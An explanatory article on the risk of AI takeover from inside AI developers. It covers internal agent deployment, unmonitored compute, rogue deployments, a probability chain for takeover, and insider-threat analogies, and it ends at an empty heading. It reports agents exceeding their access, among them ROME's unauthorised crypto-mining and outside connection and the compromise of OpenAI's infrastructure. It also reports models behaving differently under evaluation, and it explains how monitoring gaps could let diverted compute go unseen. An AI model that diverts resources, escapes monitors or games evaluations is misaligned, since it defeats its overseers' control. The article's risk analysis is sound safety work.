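# Unmonitored Computing Power, Weak Oversight and the Risk of AI Takeover from Inside an Organisation

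## AI systems at work inside the organisations that build them

In an AI takeover, an AI system would gain power over people's affairs that they did not grant and cannot take back. The system could start from inside an organisation, where it already has work to do, accounts to log in with and computing power. The risk then depends heavily on how much computing power the system can use without anyone checking what for, and on how well the organisation can notice and stop unwanted behaviour. This concern is most pressing at the companies that develop the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, because they now use their own models for much of the work of building the next ones.

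### Agents, weights and copies

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks over many steps by running code and using tools. Given a goal, an agent reads files, writes a program, runs it, checks the output and tries again, whereas a chatbot answers one question and waits for the next. Agents can work like this on their own for minutes or hours, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026).

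Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how the company uses its Claude models in its own research, describes a typical case. A routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the cluster. Claude worked through the running jobs, changed one setting at a time, found the single debugging option that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, when Anthropic would normally expect two or three days. An agent needs access to a cluster to repair it, so useful work of this kind tends to come with broad access. Agents can also start other agents, called subagents, and give them parts of the job.

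Every agent runs on a model whose weights, a file of numbers set during training, hold what the model has learned. To run the model, an organisation loads the weights onto AI chips, which use them to work out a reply one small piece of text at a time. Running the model does not change the weights, so the same file can run on as many groups of chips as the organisation has. Each group can handle many tasks at once because the chips keep a separate record of the text so far for each task. Each task is in effect a separate copy of the model. The copies have different instructions and have read different text, but they have the same abilities and tendencies, and they share any flaw in the weights. Developers guard the file closely because anyone who has it and enough chips can run the model.

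All this makes a workforce of agents quite unlike a human one. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, point out that copies of an automated researcher could work in parallel and around the clock as long as there is computing power to run them. A company with enough free chips can add a thousand agents without the recruitment it would need to add a thousand engineers.

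### Where the computing power goes

Computing power, or compute, is easiest to count in chip-hours. A chip-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. A developer divides its chip-hours among training new models, running experiments and running its existing models.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes two main stages of training. In pretraining, a raw model learns patterns from a very large body of text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it, by trial and reward, to solve problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant. Experiments are mostly smaller runs that test an idea before the developer commits to it at full scale. Inference, which means running a finished model, serves paying customers and the company's own staff.

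Agents inside the company draw on more than one of these budgets. Each agent uses inference compute for as long as it runs, and many also launch or monitor experiments that use more compute. By mid-August 2026, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices outside customers pay, and a user at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). By November, the heaviest users had reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

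The way a developer divides its chips between uses also changes quickly, which makes it hard to track. On August 7, 2026, after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI confined work on Astra to higher-security research environments. In the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, the chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the following week, while those assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. OpenAI interprets this as a sign that compute "remains valuable and flexible" and moves to other uses when a new control closes one off.

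Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half.

### Internal deployment

Internal deployment is the use of an AI system inside the organisation that built it, often before or without public release. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) wrote an early primer on the subject, *AI Behind Closed Doors*, at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They expected developers to use their most advanced systems internally first.

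AI companies use new models internally before releasing them partly because a model works before its developer has finished preparing it for the public, and staff have little reason to wait. Anthropic's charts, for example, show internal access to its model Claude Mythos Preview as a separate step before release. The larger reason is that AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable labour, so a system that can do some of their work is worth more to the company in its own laboratory than almost anywhere else. Stix and colleagues add that the company furthest ahead can automate the most research and so extend its lead. They thought that companies might eventually cut back public release to protect such a lead.

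That last prediction has so far not come true in any strong form, since both Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing new models through 2026. The prediction about order has held up better. A later Apollo report, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), finds that the companies now publicly acknowledge that their internal agents are the real frontier of what AI can do.

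The primer sets out three ways in which internal deployment can differ from public release. One is that a system in internal use may have weaker safeguards, with fewer restrictions than the public version and permission to reach and change more things. Stix and colleagues thought minimal scrutiny and incomplete guardrails were plausible, but said that no public evidence existed either way. There is now some public evidence. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it shut down the service in which its models trained until it could add significant restrictions.

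Another difference is privileged access, meaning that people and other AI systems inside the company can access the model in ways that no customer can. The last difference is privileged use, meaning that the company applies the system to its most valuable work, above all AI research. While a customer's agent might repair an online shop, an internal agent might edit the code that trains the model's successor, where an error or sabotage could carry over into later models.

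### How much of the work agents do

AI research and development involves choosing ideas, designing experiments, coding and running them, and analysing the results. Agents now do most of the coding and a growing share of the other work. The table gives the main figures that the two most forthcoming companies had published by late 2026, as Pistillo and colleagues report them. Anthropic's August figures come from its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

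| Measure | Value | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Agents at work at Anthropic | About 30,000 (August 2026) | Agents doing research and engineering at any one time |
| Anthropic code written by Claude | Over 90% (November 2026) | Share of the code merged, that is, accepted into the company's codebase |
| Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" | Under 1% (February 2026), 26% (August 2026) | Share of work in which Claude does most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise, correct and approve |
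| Agent-workdays per human workday at OpenAI | 5.7 (November 2026) | Running time of all agents in the research organisation, converted to eight-hour days, against human working time |

The 30,000 figure is a headcount, which is a poor measure of output. Pistillo and colleagues quote other Anthropic research, which found that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person to respond.

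The figure with the longest history is Claude's share of Anthropic's code, which was in the low single digits before February 2025 and had passed 80% by May 2026. Some reports already put it at 90% by then, but The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* explains that this estimate included scripts and experimental code. By November, Claude's share of merged code alone had passed 90%. The share of code Claude writes is a weak guide to how much faster the work goes, though. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In a March survey of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was that the newest model let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic suspects that this is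 somewhat high too.

"Leads" is one of six levels on a scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. The level below it is "AI collaborates", where agents do large chunks of the work under close human direction. More than 90% of Anthropic's AI research is at that level or above, and the company reports full autonomy in none of the work it measured. Pistillo and colleagues object that Anthropic publishes only the overall shares. A share of 26% could mean that Claude leads about a quarter of the tasks in every project, or that it leads every task in a quarter of the projects. In the second case, people would already be approving results and deciding few of the details in whole lines of research.

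OpenAI's ratio has risen quickly. Agents' total running time was below total human working time before June 2026, but by mid-August it had reached 3.1 agent-workdays for each human one. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 hours of agent time for every eight hours that a person works. By the same calculation, 5.7 workdays are 45.6 hours. Many agents run at once, and some of that time goes on failed attempts, so the ratio does not mean that agents do the work of 5.7 people for each employee. Udinmwen reports that in November OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models.

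People have mainly kept the choice of direction for themselves. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents produced in August, and OpenAI says that people set its research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. But the division of work is changing. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, for roughly $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment themselves, although people had picked the problem and written the scoring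 rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

The companies chose these measures themselves and publish them voluntarily, at irregular intervals and each by its own method, so comparing Anthropic's 26% with OpenAI's 5.7 doesn't show which company has handed over more work. Both companies also sell coding agents, which gives them a reason to favour large numbers. There are few outside checks. The most thorough is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Pistillo and colleagues' summary, METR still concluded that internal AI systems are probably helping Anthropic to improve its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The exact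 multipliers deserve some doubt, but it is much harder to doubt that agents now do a large part of the work and that people look at only a tiny part of what the agents do.

### Misalignment

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. These goals need not be grand or hostile. For example, a model rewarded in training for getting a program to pass tests may learn to tamper with the tests instead of fixing the program. Misalignment is different from incompetence, since a misaligned system can be very good at achieving its goals.

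No developer claims to have solved this problem. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" (quoted by Pistillo and colleagues). Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, cites the company's uncertainties about alignment as the reason to avoid letting AI systems build their own successors without human oversight. Tests cannot reliably show whether a model is aligned, because models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

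## The argument that an inside position favours takeover

A company that cannot be sure its agents are aligned needs to know what a misaligned one could do from where it works. One worrying answer is that an agent inside the company is well placed to seize control, first of the company and then of more. The argument has five premises:

1. The AI system wants something that its overseers would refuse.
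2. Its position lets it use a lot of compute.
3. Oversight is too thin to notice what the system is doing, or to stop it in time.
4. The system can turn compute and time into control of the organisation.
5. It can turn control of the organisation into control beyond it.

A system "wants" something, in the sense used here, if it steadily acts to bring it about. The word implies no feelings or malice. Stix and colleagues imagine how such a want could arise in an AI system with the broad mission of improving AI research. The system begins by cutting the cost of training to a third, and its impressed developers give it harder problems, more resources and more freedom. It then runs into lengthy ethics reviews, legal checks and people who try to change its goal. Whenever it quietly gets round one of these, its research goes better, so the habit is rewarded. In the extreme case, the system ends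 up seeking power for its own sake.

The example rests on a hypothesis called instrumental convergence, which holds that very different goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown, because these help with almost any goal. Whether real systems behave this way is an empirical question that an imagined example can't settle.

The premise about compute is the easiest to accept. AI companies already give their staff the use of very large clusters, and Stix and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that a system helping to train its successor would also get large amounts of compute. The premise about weak oversight could hold even at a fairly careful company. Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures*, which makes a related case, assumes that companies put substantial effort into making their AI systems behave well in everyday situations but are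 not especially vigilant about takeover. Such a company could catch most bad code and still miss a slow, deliberate attempt to gain power.

The last two premises are the hardest to defend. Stix and colleagues move from hidden resources to covert control of the whole company in one sentence and say little about the steps in between.

### What "well placed" means

According to this argument, an AI system that wanted control would be more likely to gain it from inside an AI company than from somewhere else, such as an online shop's help desk. This does not mean that a system inside the company is likely to try, just as most bank cashiers never try to steal from the bank, although they are better placed to do so than customers. The chance of success from inside could also be many times higher than from elsewhere and still be small.

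In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) treat harm as requiring a system to have the means to cause it, the motive to do so and the opportunity to do it undetected. In the five premises, what the system wants is the motive, while compute and weak oversight supply most of the opportunity. Turning that compute and weak oversight into control depends mainly on means, or the system's ability. An inside position therefore gives a system much more opportunity but does not give it a motive.

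Delaney and colleagues expect some of these defences to hold up better than others over time. A company that relies on its models lacking the means will find that position harder to defend as the models improve. Access controls and monitoring, which limit opportunity, are most useful when the company regularly tests them with attacks. In the long run, they think motive will probably matter most, because a capable system in wide use may have both the means and the opportunity.

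### Where the argument comes from

Most of the argument took shape within about a year. In the first half of 2024 the AI researcher Richard Ngo posted a thread on what he called "internal deployment" threat models, which he republished that July as *Twitter thread on AI takeover scenarios* (Ngo, 2024). He was responding to a former colleague who had argued that society is nowhere near ready for AI as capable as people, and he wanted to show what a large failure of alignment might look like. The thread describes a single scenario, set in a world where such AI already helps with a wide range of tasks.

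Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a group that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, introduced the main technical term for this idea, "rogue deployment" (defined below), in June 2024. In a February 2025 interview, his colleague Ryan Greenblatt applied the term to a company that has handed nearly all its research to AI. He argued that the systems would write so much code, and work so fast, that they could use a large share of the company's compute unmonitored. Staff might not even know which code had run. Stix and colleagues' primer, published a little later, added the steps from hidden resources to control of the company and beyond.

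These four sources are less independent than they appear. Shlegeris and Greenblatt work together, and the primer draws on Greenblatt's research. They also disagree with many people about the later premises. Greenblatt said that one big source of disagreement is how much sheer thinking power helps with a takeover, although he could list several routes to one. He also described a scenario in which the chance of takeover at any one moment is not very high when AI first runs the whole company, then rises if the systems improve faster than the safeguards.

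### Two definitions of a rogue deployment

*AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, by Shlegeris of Redwood Research, considers a model powerful enough to cause a catastrophe if its developer took no precautions. The developer therefore applies safety measures, such as monitors, to every use of the model, including internal use. Shlegeris defines a rogue deployment as one where those measures are absent. For example, an AI system might secretly run itself in its own data centre, or a thief might take the weights and run them elsewhere.

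A catastrophe can happen either because the safety measures stay in place but fail to catch what is going on, or because something goes wrong that allows a rogue deployment, which then causes the catastrophe. Shlegeris worries more about rogue deployments, at least for systems that are not far more intelligent than people. To gain power over the world, such a system would have to take a very large number of actions, and a working monitor might catch any of them. Starting a rogue deployment may take only a few actions, and after that the system faces far fewer checks.

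The best reason for treating compute and oversight together is that the danger comes from an AI having somewhere to run unobserved, which requires both available compute and weak oversight. Shlegeris suspects that rogue deployments inside the company may be much harder to prevent than weight theft, because a company can make theft harder by limiting how much data leaves its data centre. Internal deployments are easier to end than deployments of stolen weights, though, since the company knows where the chips are and can shut down the whole site.

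METR's *Progress Report* (2026) defines a rogue deployment differently, as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The two definitions often agree, but they differ if an engineer in a hurry switches off the monitor and leaves a hundred agents working over the weekend. This is a rogue deployment by Shlegeris's definition, because the safety measures are absent, and his examples include employees who skip them out of laziness. It isn't one by METR's definition, because a person knows about the agents and gave them permission.

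Conversely, METR's definition covers some cases that Shlegeris's doesn't. For example, an agent might use the company's ordinary service to start fifty copies of itself that nobody asked for, while a monitor reads everything the copies do and flags nothing.

METR's version is better for describing what an AI system does on its own initiative, which is the main subject of a takeover argument. But it leaves out the engineer's weekend, when a misaligned agent would have had as much freedom as if it had escaped. Shlegeris's version is more useful for measuring how much compute goes unchecked.

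METR used its own definition in a risk assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. It found that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. This supports the premise that oversight may miss a small deployment, but counts against the premise that oversight would fail for long enough to matter. The finding is old for this field. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and its assessment came before agents compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure in July.

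### Do compute and oversight add or multiply?

The table gives an invented example of each combination of more or less compute and strong or weak oversight. A misaligned agent could use 10,000 chips in the two organisations with more compute and 10 in the two with less. Strong oversight stops the misuse after an hour, while weak oversight takes 30 days, or 720 hours.

| | Strong oversight | Weak oversight |
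|---|---|---|
| Much compute | An AI developer whose independent monitors cover every agent and whose staff can stop any job: 10,000 chip-hours | A technology company with vast compute and a handful of safety staff: 7,200,000 chip-hours |
| Little compute | A hospital where a person approves each action of its one agent: 10 chip-hours | A small firm with a few agents and no safety staff: 7,200 chip-hours |

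The two factors seem to multiply rather than add. An agent gains chips multiplied by the hours before somebody stops it, so the technology company offers it 1,000 times as much as the small firm, where nobody is watching but there is very little to take. Adding the factors would make the technology company only about twice as worrying as the small firm, since it has two problems where the firm has one. Multiplying them also makes the small firm and the well-run AI developer about equally exposed.

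Whether the factors add or multiply affects where effort is best spent. If they added, strong oversight at the technology company would remove about half of the problem. In the table they multiply, so it removes all but 1/720. Strong oversight at the small firm achieves the same proportional reduction but removes only 7,190 chip-hours.

Multiplying the factors is still only an approximation, because danger need not rise in proportion to chip-hours. Shlegeris thinks that a rogue deployment with only 10 chips for one hour could take thousands of unrestricted actions in search of a longer-lasting foothold. If so, the first few chip-hours add far more danger than the average one, and 10,000 chip-hours are less than a thousand times safer than 10 million. The factors can also reinforce each other, since an agent with more compute can put more work into avoiding notice, and avoiding notice gives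 it longer to gain compute.

Some harm needs no stolen compute. A misaligned system might do its assigned work slightly wrong, for example by skewing safety research so that a dangerous model looks safe. Shlegeris counts this as a catastrophe without a rogue deployment. The system is authorised to use the compute, so catching the harm depends on whether anyone checks the results. This risk is better treated as additional to the risk from stolen compute, and a company that accounted for every chip would still have some of it.

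### Putting numbers on the premises

For the whole argument to go through, all five premises must hold. Their joint probability is

P(1 and 2 and 3 and 4 and 5) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3) × P(5 | 1, 2, 3, 4),

where the upright bar means "given". P(3 | 1, 2), for instance, is the chance that oversight is too thin, given that the system has an unwelcome aim and the use of much compute. The numbers below are made up to show the method.

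| Premise | Probability, given the premises above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| The system wants something its overseers would refuse | 30% | 30% |
| It can use a lot of compute | 60% | 18% |
| Oversight is too thin | 40% | 7.2% |
| It can gain control of the organisation | 30% | 2.2% |
| It can gain control beyond the organisation | 50% | 1.1% |

By these figures, an inside position makes a system that already has the motive 12 times as likely to succeed, though success is unlikely with or without it. For such a system, the remaining four numbers multiply to 3.6%. If the same system worked on a help desk, its chance of using a lot of compute would be perhaps 5%. With the other three numbers unchanged, the product would fall to 0.3%.

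The best-known published estimate of this kind comes from Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which covers AI takeover in general, not only from inside an organisation. According to the summary *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of the steps in his argument to get roughly a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070, and a year later raised this to more than 10%.

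Many people distrust such chains of probabilities, with good reason. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* presents Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that enough stages can make anything look improbable, because people are reluctant to assign very high probabilities. Someone who never gives a step more than 80% can't get above 33% with five steps, or 11% with ten. Yet high probabilities are sometimes right. When prediction markets gave a candidate a 75% chance of winning a party's presidential nomination, this implied roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance of getting through the convention.

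A chain of premises also counts only one route to catastrophe. Carlsmith grants that his result may depend too much on the number of premises, and calls his estimates lower bounds because a catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false. Eli, reviewing *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, objects more broadly that Carlsmith's steps describe how a catastrophe might come about, as though safety were the default. Asking instead what it would take to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely might well lead to a higher estimate of the risk.

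Chains can also make a story seem too likely. In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky describes an experiment in which 68% of subjects thought it more probable that President Reagan would both support unwed mothers and cut aid to local governments than that he would support unwed mothers. Two things can never be more likely together than either one alone, but the extra detail makes the story easier to picture. Details such as hidden copies and a captured boardroom make a takeover scenario seem more likely in the same way. The five premises also leave out a step, which is that the system actually attempts a takeover. A system with a 3.6% chance of success, and a good chance of being retrained or deleted if it fails, might wait. If it tries half the time, the 1.1% above becomes about 0.5%.

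In the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith replies that refusing to split up a claim also has a drawback, because it can hide how many things must all be true for the claim to hold. He added an appendix that uses fewer premises and reverses the claims, so that readers could check whether their answer changed.

A more useful reply is that the premises are correlated. Suppose a system is equally likely to be a strong or a weak strategist. Each of the last four premises has an 80% chance of holding if the system is strong and a 20% chance if it is weak, independently of the others in either case. Each premise then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the four chances gives about 6%. But the correct probability that all four hold is the average of 41% for a strong system and 0.2% for a weak one, which is about 21%.

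The formula is correct, but the conditional probabilities put into it should be 50%, 68%, 76% and 79%, rather than 50% each time. They rise because each premise that holds is further evidence that the system is strong. People find it hard to adjust for this in their heads, so they tend to give later premises much the same probability as they would have without the earlier ones.

Some of the steps may also be negatively correlated. The companies with the most compute can best afford monitors and safety staff, so plentiful compute may make thin oversight less likely. An organisation careless enough to lose control of its systems may also be too unimportant for its capture to matter much outside. I expect shared causes, such as a system's general ability, to outweigh these effects, but there are no data on takeovers to check this against. The 1.1% is therefore not a forecast, and the chain is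 more useful for estimating how much a safeguard would help. If better monitoring cut the oversight figure from 40% to 4% and changed nothing else, the total would fall by 90% whatever the other numbers were.

### Human insiders

The last four premises would apply equally to a person who wanted power. An executive or engineer who directs thousands of agents can use a lot of compute, may escape notice, and might use these advantages to gain control. Stix and colleagues treat this as a second threat alongside misaligned AI. In their scenario, an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the company's next system and begin to use it for their own ends, possibly without having planned to. Corporate abuse normally leaves a paper trail and needs many helpers, who may refuse or talk, but agents could do the helpers' work.

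The primer leaves out rogue employees and spies who misuse or steal a model. Shlegeris includes them, along with outside hackers who might run a model inside the company's data centre if they could not get its weights out. Delaney and colleagues ask the same questions about means, motive and opportunity for both people and AI systems.

We can learn from a long record of human insiders. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) reduces the usual American definition of insider risk to authorised access and an action that does harm, whether or not the insider intends it. Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official, used his access to pass counterintelligence to a foreign state and hid it for decades. Terry Childs, the main network engineer for the city of San Francisco, denied the city administrative control over parts of its own network. His case shows on a small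 scale how an insider can turn access into control, but also how limited that control can be, since the city still had its police and courts.

Pistillo and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the insider risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the human kind. A human conspirator has to recruit others and trust them, while copies of one model may share the same aim from the start. On the other hand, a company can test a model thousands of times before giving it access, which it can't do with an engineer.

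Shlegeris suggests that defences against rogue insiders and outside attackers might mostly be enough against scheming AI systems of about human ability. Defences designed for scheming AI are less likely to be enough against insiders and outside attackers. For example, a monitor that stops every misaligned agent offers little protection against an executive with the authority to turn it off.

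## Unmonitored computing power: what counts and what it is worth

Compute is unmonitored when no person or system independent of the agent using it checks what the agent does with it. The agent's own reports don't count as monitoring, because a misaligned agent could falsify them. Prior approval doesn't count either, because a manager who approved a job knows what it was for but not what it is doing later.

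### Unauthorised, unwatched or not understood

The most familiar problem is unauthorised use, such as an agent starting extra copies of itself or running its own program on chips the company meant for something else. But unauthorised compute can still be monitored, since a working monitor may be reading everything the copies do.

Authorised use of computing power can also go unwatched, for example when an engineer in a hurry switches off the monitor for the weekend. At organisations without automated monitors, most of what agents do is probably unwatched, since few people have time to read an agent's work line by line.

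Sometimes people do watch, but don't understand what they see. Pistillo and colleagues quote a developer's warning that its teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand". They expect the problem to grow as agents take over deciding what to research, because staff may then lose track of the agents' goals as well as their methods.

Compute of this kind counts as monitored only if what the agent does with it could change the result of the check. If a reviewer would have approved the job whatever the agent was doing with the chips, the review provides no evidence of how they were used, and the compute is effectively unmonitored. A reviewer who can follow most of the work gives partial protection. Any figure for a company's unmonitored compute therefore depends on how good a check must be to count as monitoring.

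These problems also need different remedies. Tighter permissions don't help when work is authorised but nobody watches it, and adding a second reviewer helps little if they understand the work no better than the first.

### What a bill or a utilisation chart shows

Companies keep detailed records of their compute, but mostly to control costs. A cloud bill lists the type of chip, the hours and the account that ordered them. A utilisation chart shows how much of the time each chip was busy, or how close it came to its top speed. Neither shows what the chip was doing. It could be busy for 95% of an hour training a model, mining cryptocurrency or running an agent nobody asked for.

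Telling these uses apart requires knowing which program ran, who started it and what it produced, and comparing this with the job's purpose. Reconciling compute records, which means comparing the chip-hours declared for jobs with the chip-hours the hardware delivered, can uncover an undeclared job, but it can't show that a declared job was used for something else.

An odd rise or fall on a chart might still reveal misuse, but ordinary use is uneven too. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model makes many attempts at a task before each round of training. Most attempts finish quickly but a few run very long, leaving many chips nearly idle, so some systems repeatedly move chips between running attempts and training. Legitimate shifts can also be much larger, as when OpenAI suddenly moved chips away from Astra.

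Cloud companies also own much of this hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). These companies can measure electricity and network traffic independently of a customer's agents, but they usually know little about what the customer's jobs are for.

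### The ROME incident

Such an outside view exposed a real diversion of compute at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on a coding agent called ROME, describes the incident. ROME's developers trained it partly by reinforcement learning on tasks inside sandboxes, or closed-off computing environments. Each sandbox had its own limits on network access, and a small program between the sandbox and the outside network enforced rules on outgoing traffic.

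Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic probed the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfigured network rule or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs. When the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its own logs, it found that the strange traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the AI agent was running code, and that the agent had started the actions itself. Without being told to, the agent had diverted chips from training to mine cryptocurrency and, in the most striking instance, opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer.

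The firewall monitored the network independently of both the agent and the training team. The team's training curves, which show how well a model is learning its tasks, did not provide the first warning. The team also had logs of the agent's actions, detailed enough to settle the question afterwards, but it mentions no person or program checking them for misbehaviour at the time, and no check on what the chips were computing. The training runs were therefore largely unwatched, and although the runs were authorised, the mining inside them was not.

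The company was somewhat lucky that the agent used the chips for mining. Miners have to exchange data with the outside world to earn anything, and the firewall could detect that traffic. If the agent had used the chips for work that stayed inside the data centre, there would have been much less for the firewall to detect.

The team calls the behaviour "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning. The phrase is odd because an instrumental act serves a further aim and a side effect doesn't. The team says the tasks required neither the mining nor the connection, and it doesn't explain how either would have improved ROME's score. The evidence fits two explanations. Training may have encouraged the agent to try whatever a machine could do, including mining, which people often do with spare chips. Or the agent may have been gathering resources in the sense relevant to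 the takeover argument.

The team doesn't say how many episodes, chips or hours were involved, so the diversion could have been very small. But the incident shows that an agent can use a company's chips for its own purposes before the people training it notice.

### How much compute the companies have

Knowing the total amount of compute helps in working out what a diverted share is worth. The estimates below are for the end of 2025 and come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They are given in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one Nvidia H100 chip, measured in 8-bit operations. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3.

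| Developer | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The ranges are wide because developers rarely disclose which chips they have. OpenAI has at least published its power capacity, which rose from 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 1.9 gigawatts a year later. For Google and Meta, Epoch AI also has to guess how much of each company's hardware goes to its AI laboratory.

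All these figures are a year old and probably much too low. The world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If Anthropic's capacity has grown at the same rate, the company now has nearly 4 million H100-equivalents. Its capacity may have grown faster, since Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts its spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

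### From compute to agents

A simple formula converts diverted compute into a workforce:

agents = (share diverted × total compute) / compute per agent

Suppose a misaligned agent diverts 1% of the computing capacity that runs Anthropic's roughly 30,000 agents. That is enough to run about 300 agents, regardless of how many chips are involved. Running without a break, they would provide 50,400 agent-hours in a 168-hour week. At human speed, this equals 1,260 working weeks of 40 hours, or about 25 years of one person's work.

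The comparison with 25 years overstates what the agents could do in one way, because 300 agents working side by side for a week can't build on each other's results as one person can over decades. It also doesn't account for differences in speed and quality. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, apply the same arithmetic to all the world's chips and point out that agents can work much faster than people, although the quality varies.

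The figure of 300 could be too high, because it is based on agents working all the time. Claude sessions at Anthropic spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person, and a waiting session needs little computation. If the count of 30,000 includes waiting sessions, only about 6,000 are active at any moment. Diverted agents would have no person to wait for, so the same 1% might run only 60 of them non-stop. Together they would do 252 working weeks of work in a week.

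On the other hand, 1% of the capacity that runs internal agents is far less than 1% of a company's compute, because most of a developer's chips do other things. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between serving users and research, including training. An agent that could take chips from any of these uses would have access to much more compute.

Chips also differ in how well they run agents. The H100-equivalent measures only operations per second, but *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) also takes into account memory and the links between chips. While a model generates text, chips spend much of their time fetching its weights and the record of the text so far. Newer hardware has improved faster at this than at raw arithmetic. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while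 compute grew 2.6 times.

Individual chips can differ greatly in how much work they do. NVIDIA describes a test that replays recorded coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve at a required speed. With the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, one GB300 chip served 57.5 agents at once and an older H200 served 1.4, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*.

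The most capable models need more compute per agent. Li and Bye estimate that the chips produced over about two years could run 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Running today's best models, the same chips would do the work of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, equivalent to about 33 million to 167 million agents running non-stop. The best models therefore need roughly 11 to 57 times as much hardware per agent, so each GB300 could run very roughly one to five agents.

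At that rate, 300 agents need between 60 and 300 chips. A GB300 is worth about 2.5 H100s in 8-bit operations, so even 300 of them are less than 0.1% of the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025. If that compute were all in GB300s, 1% of it would run between 5,000 and 24,000 agents. Real fleets mix many kinds of chip, so these figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates. But an agent that diverted "1% of the compute" could have 60 helpers or 24,000, depending on what the percentage refers to.

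### The Navier–Stokes run as a measure of scale

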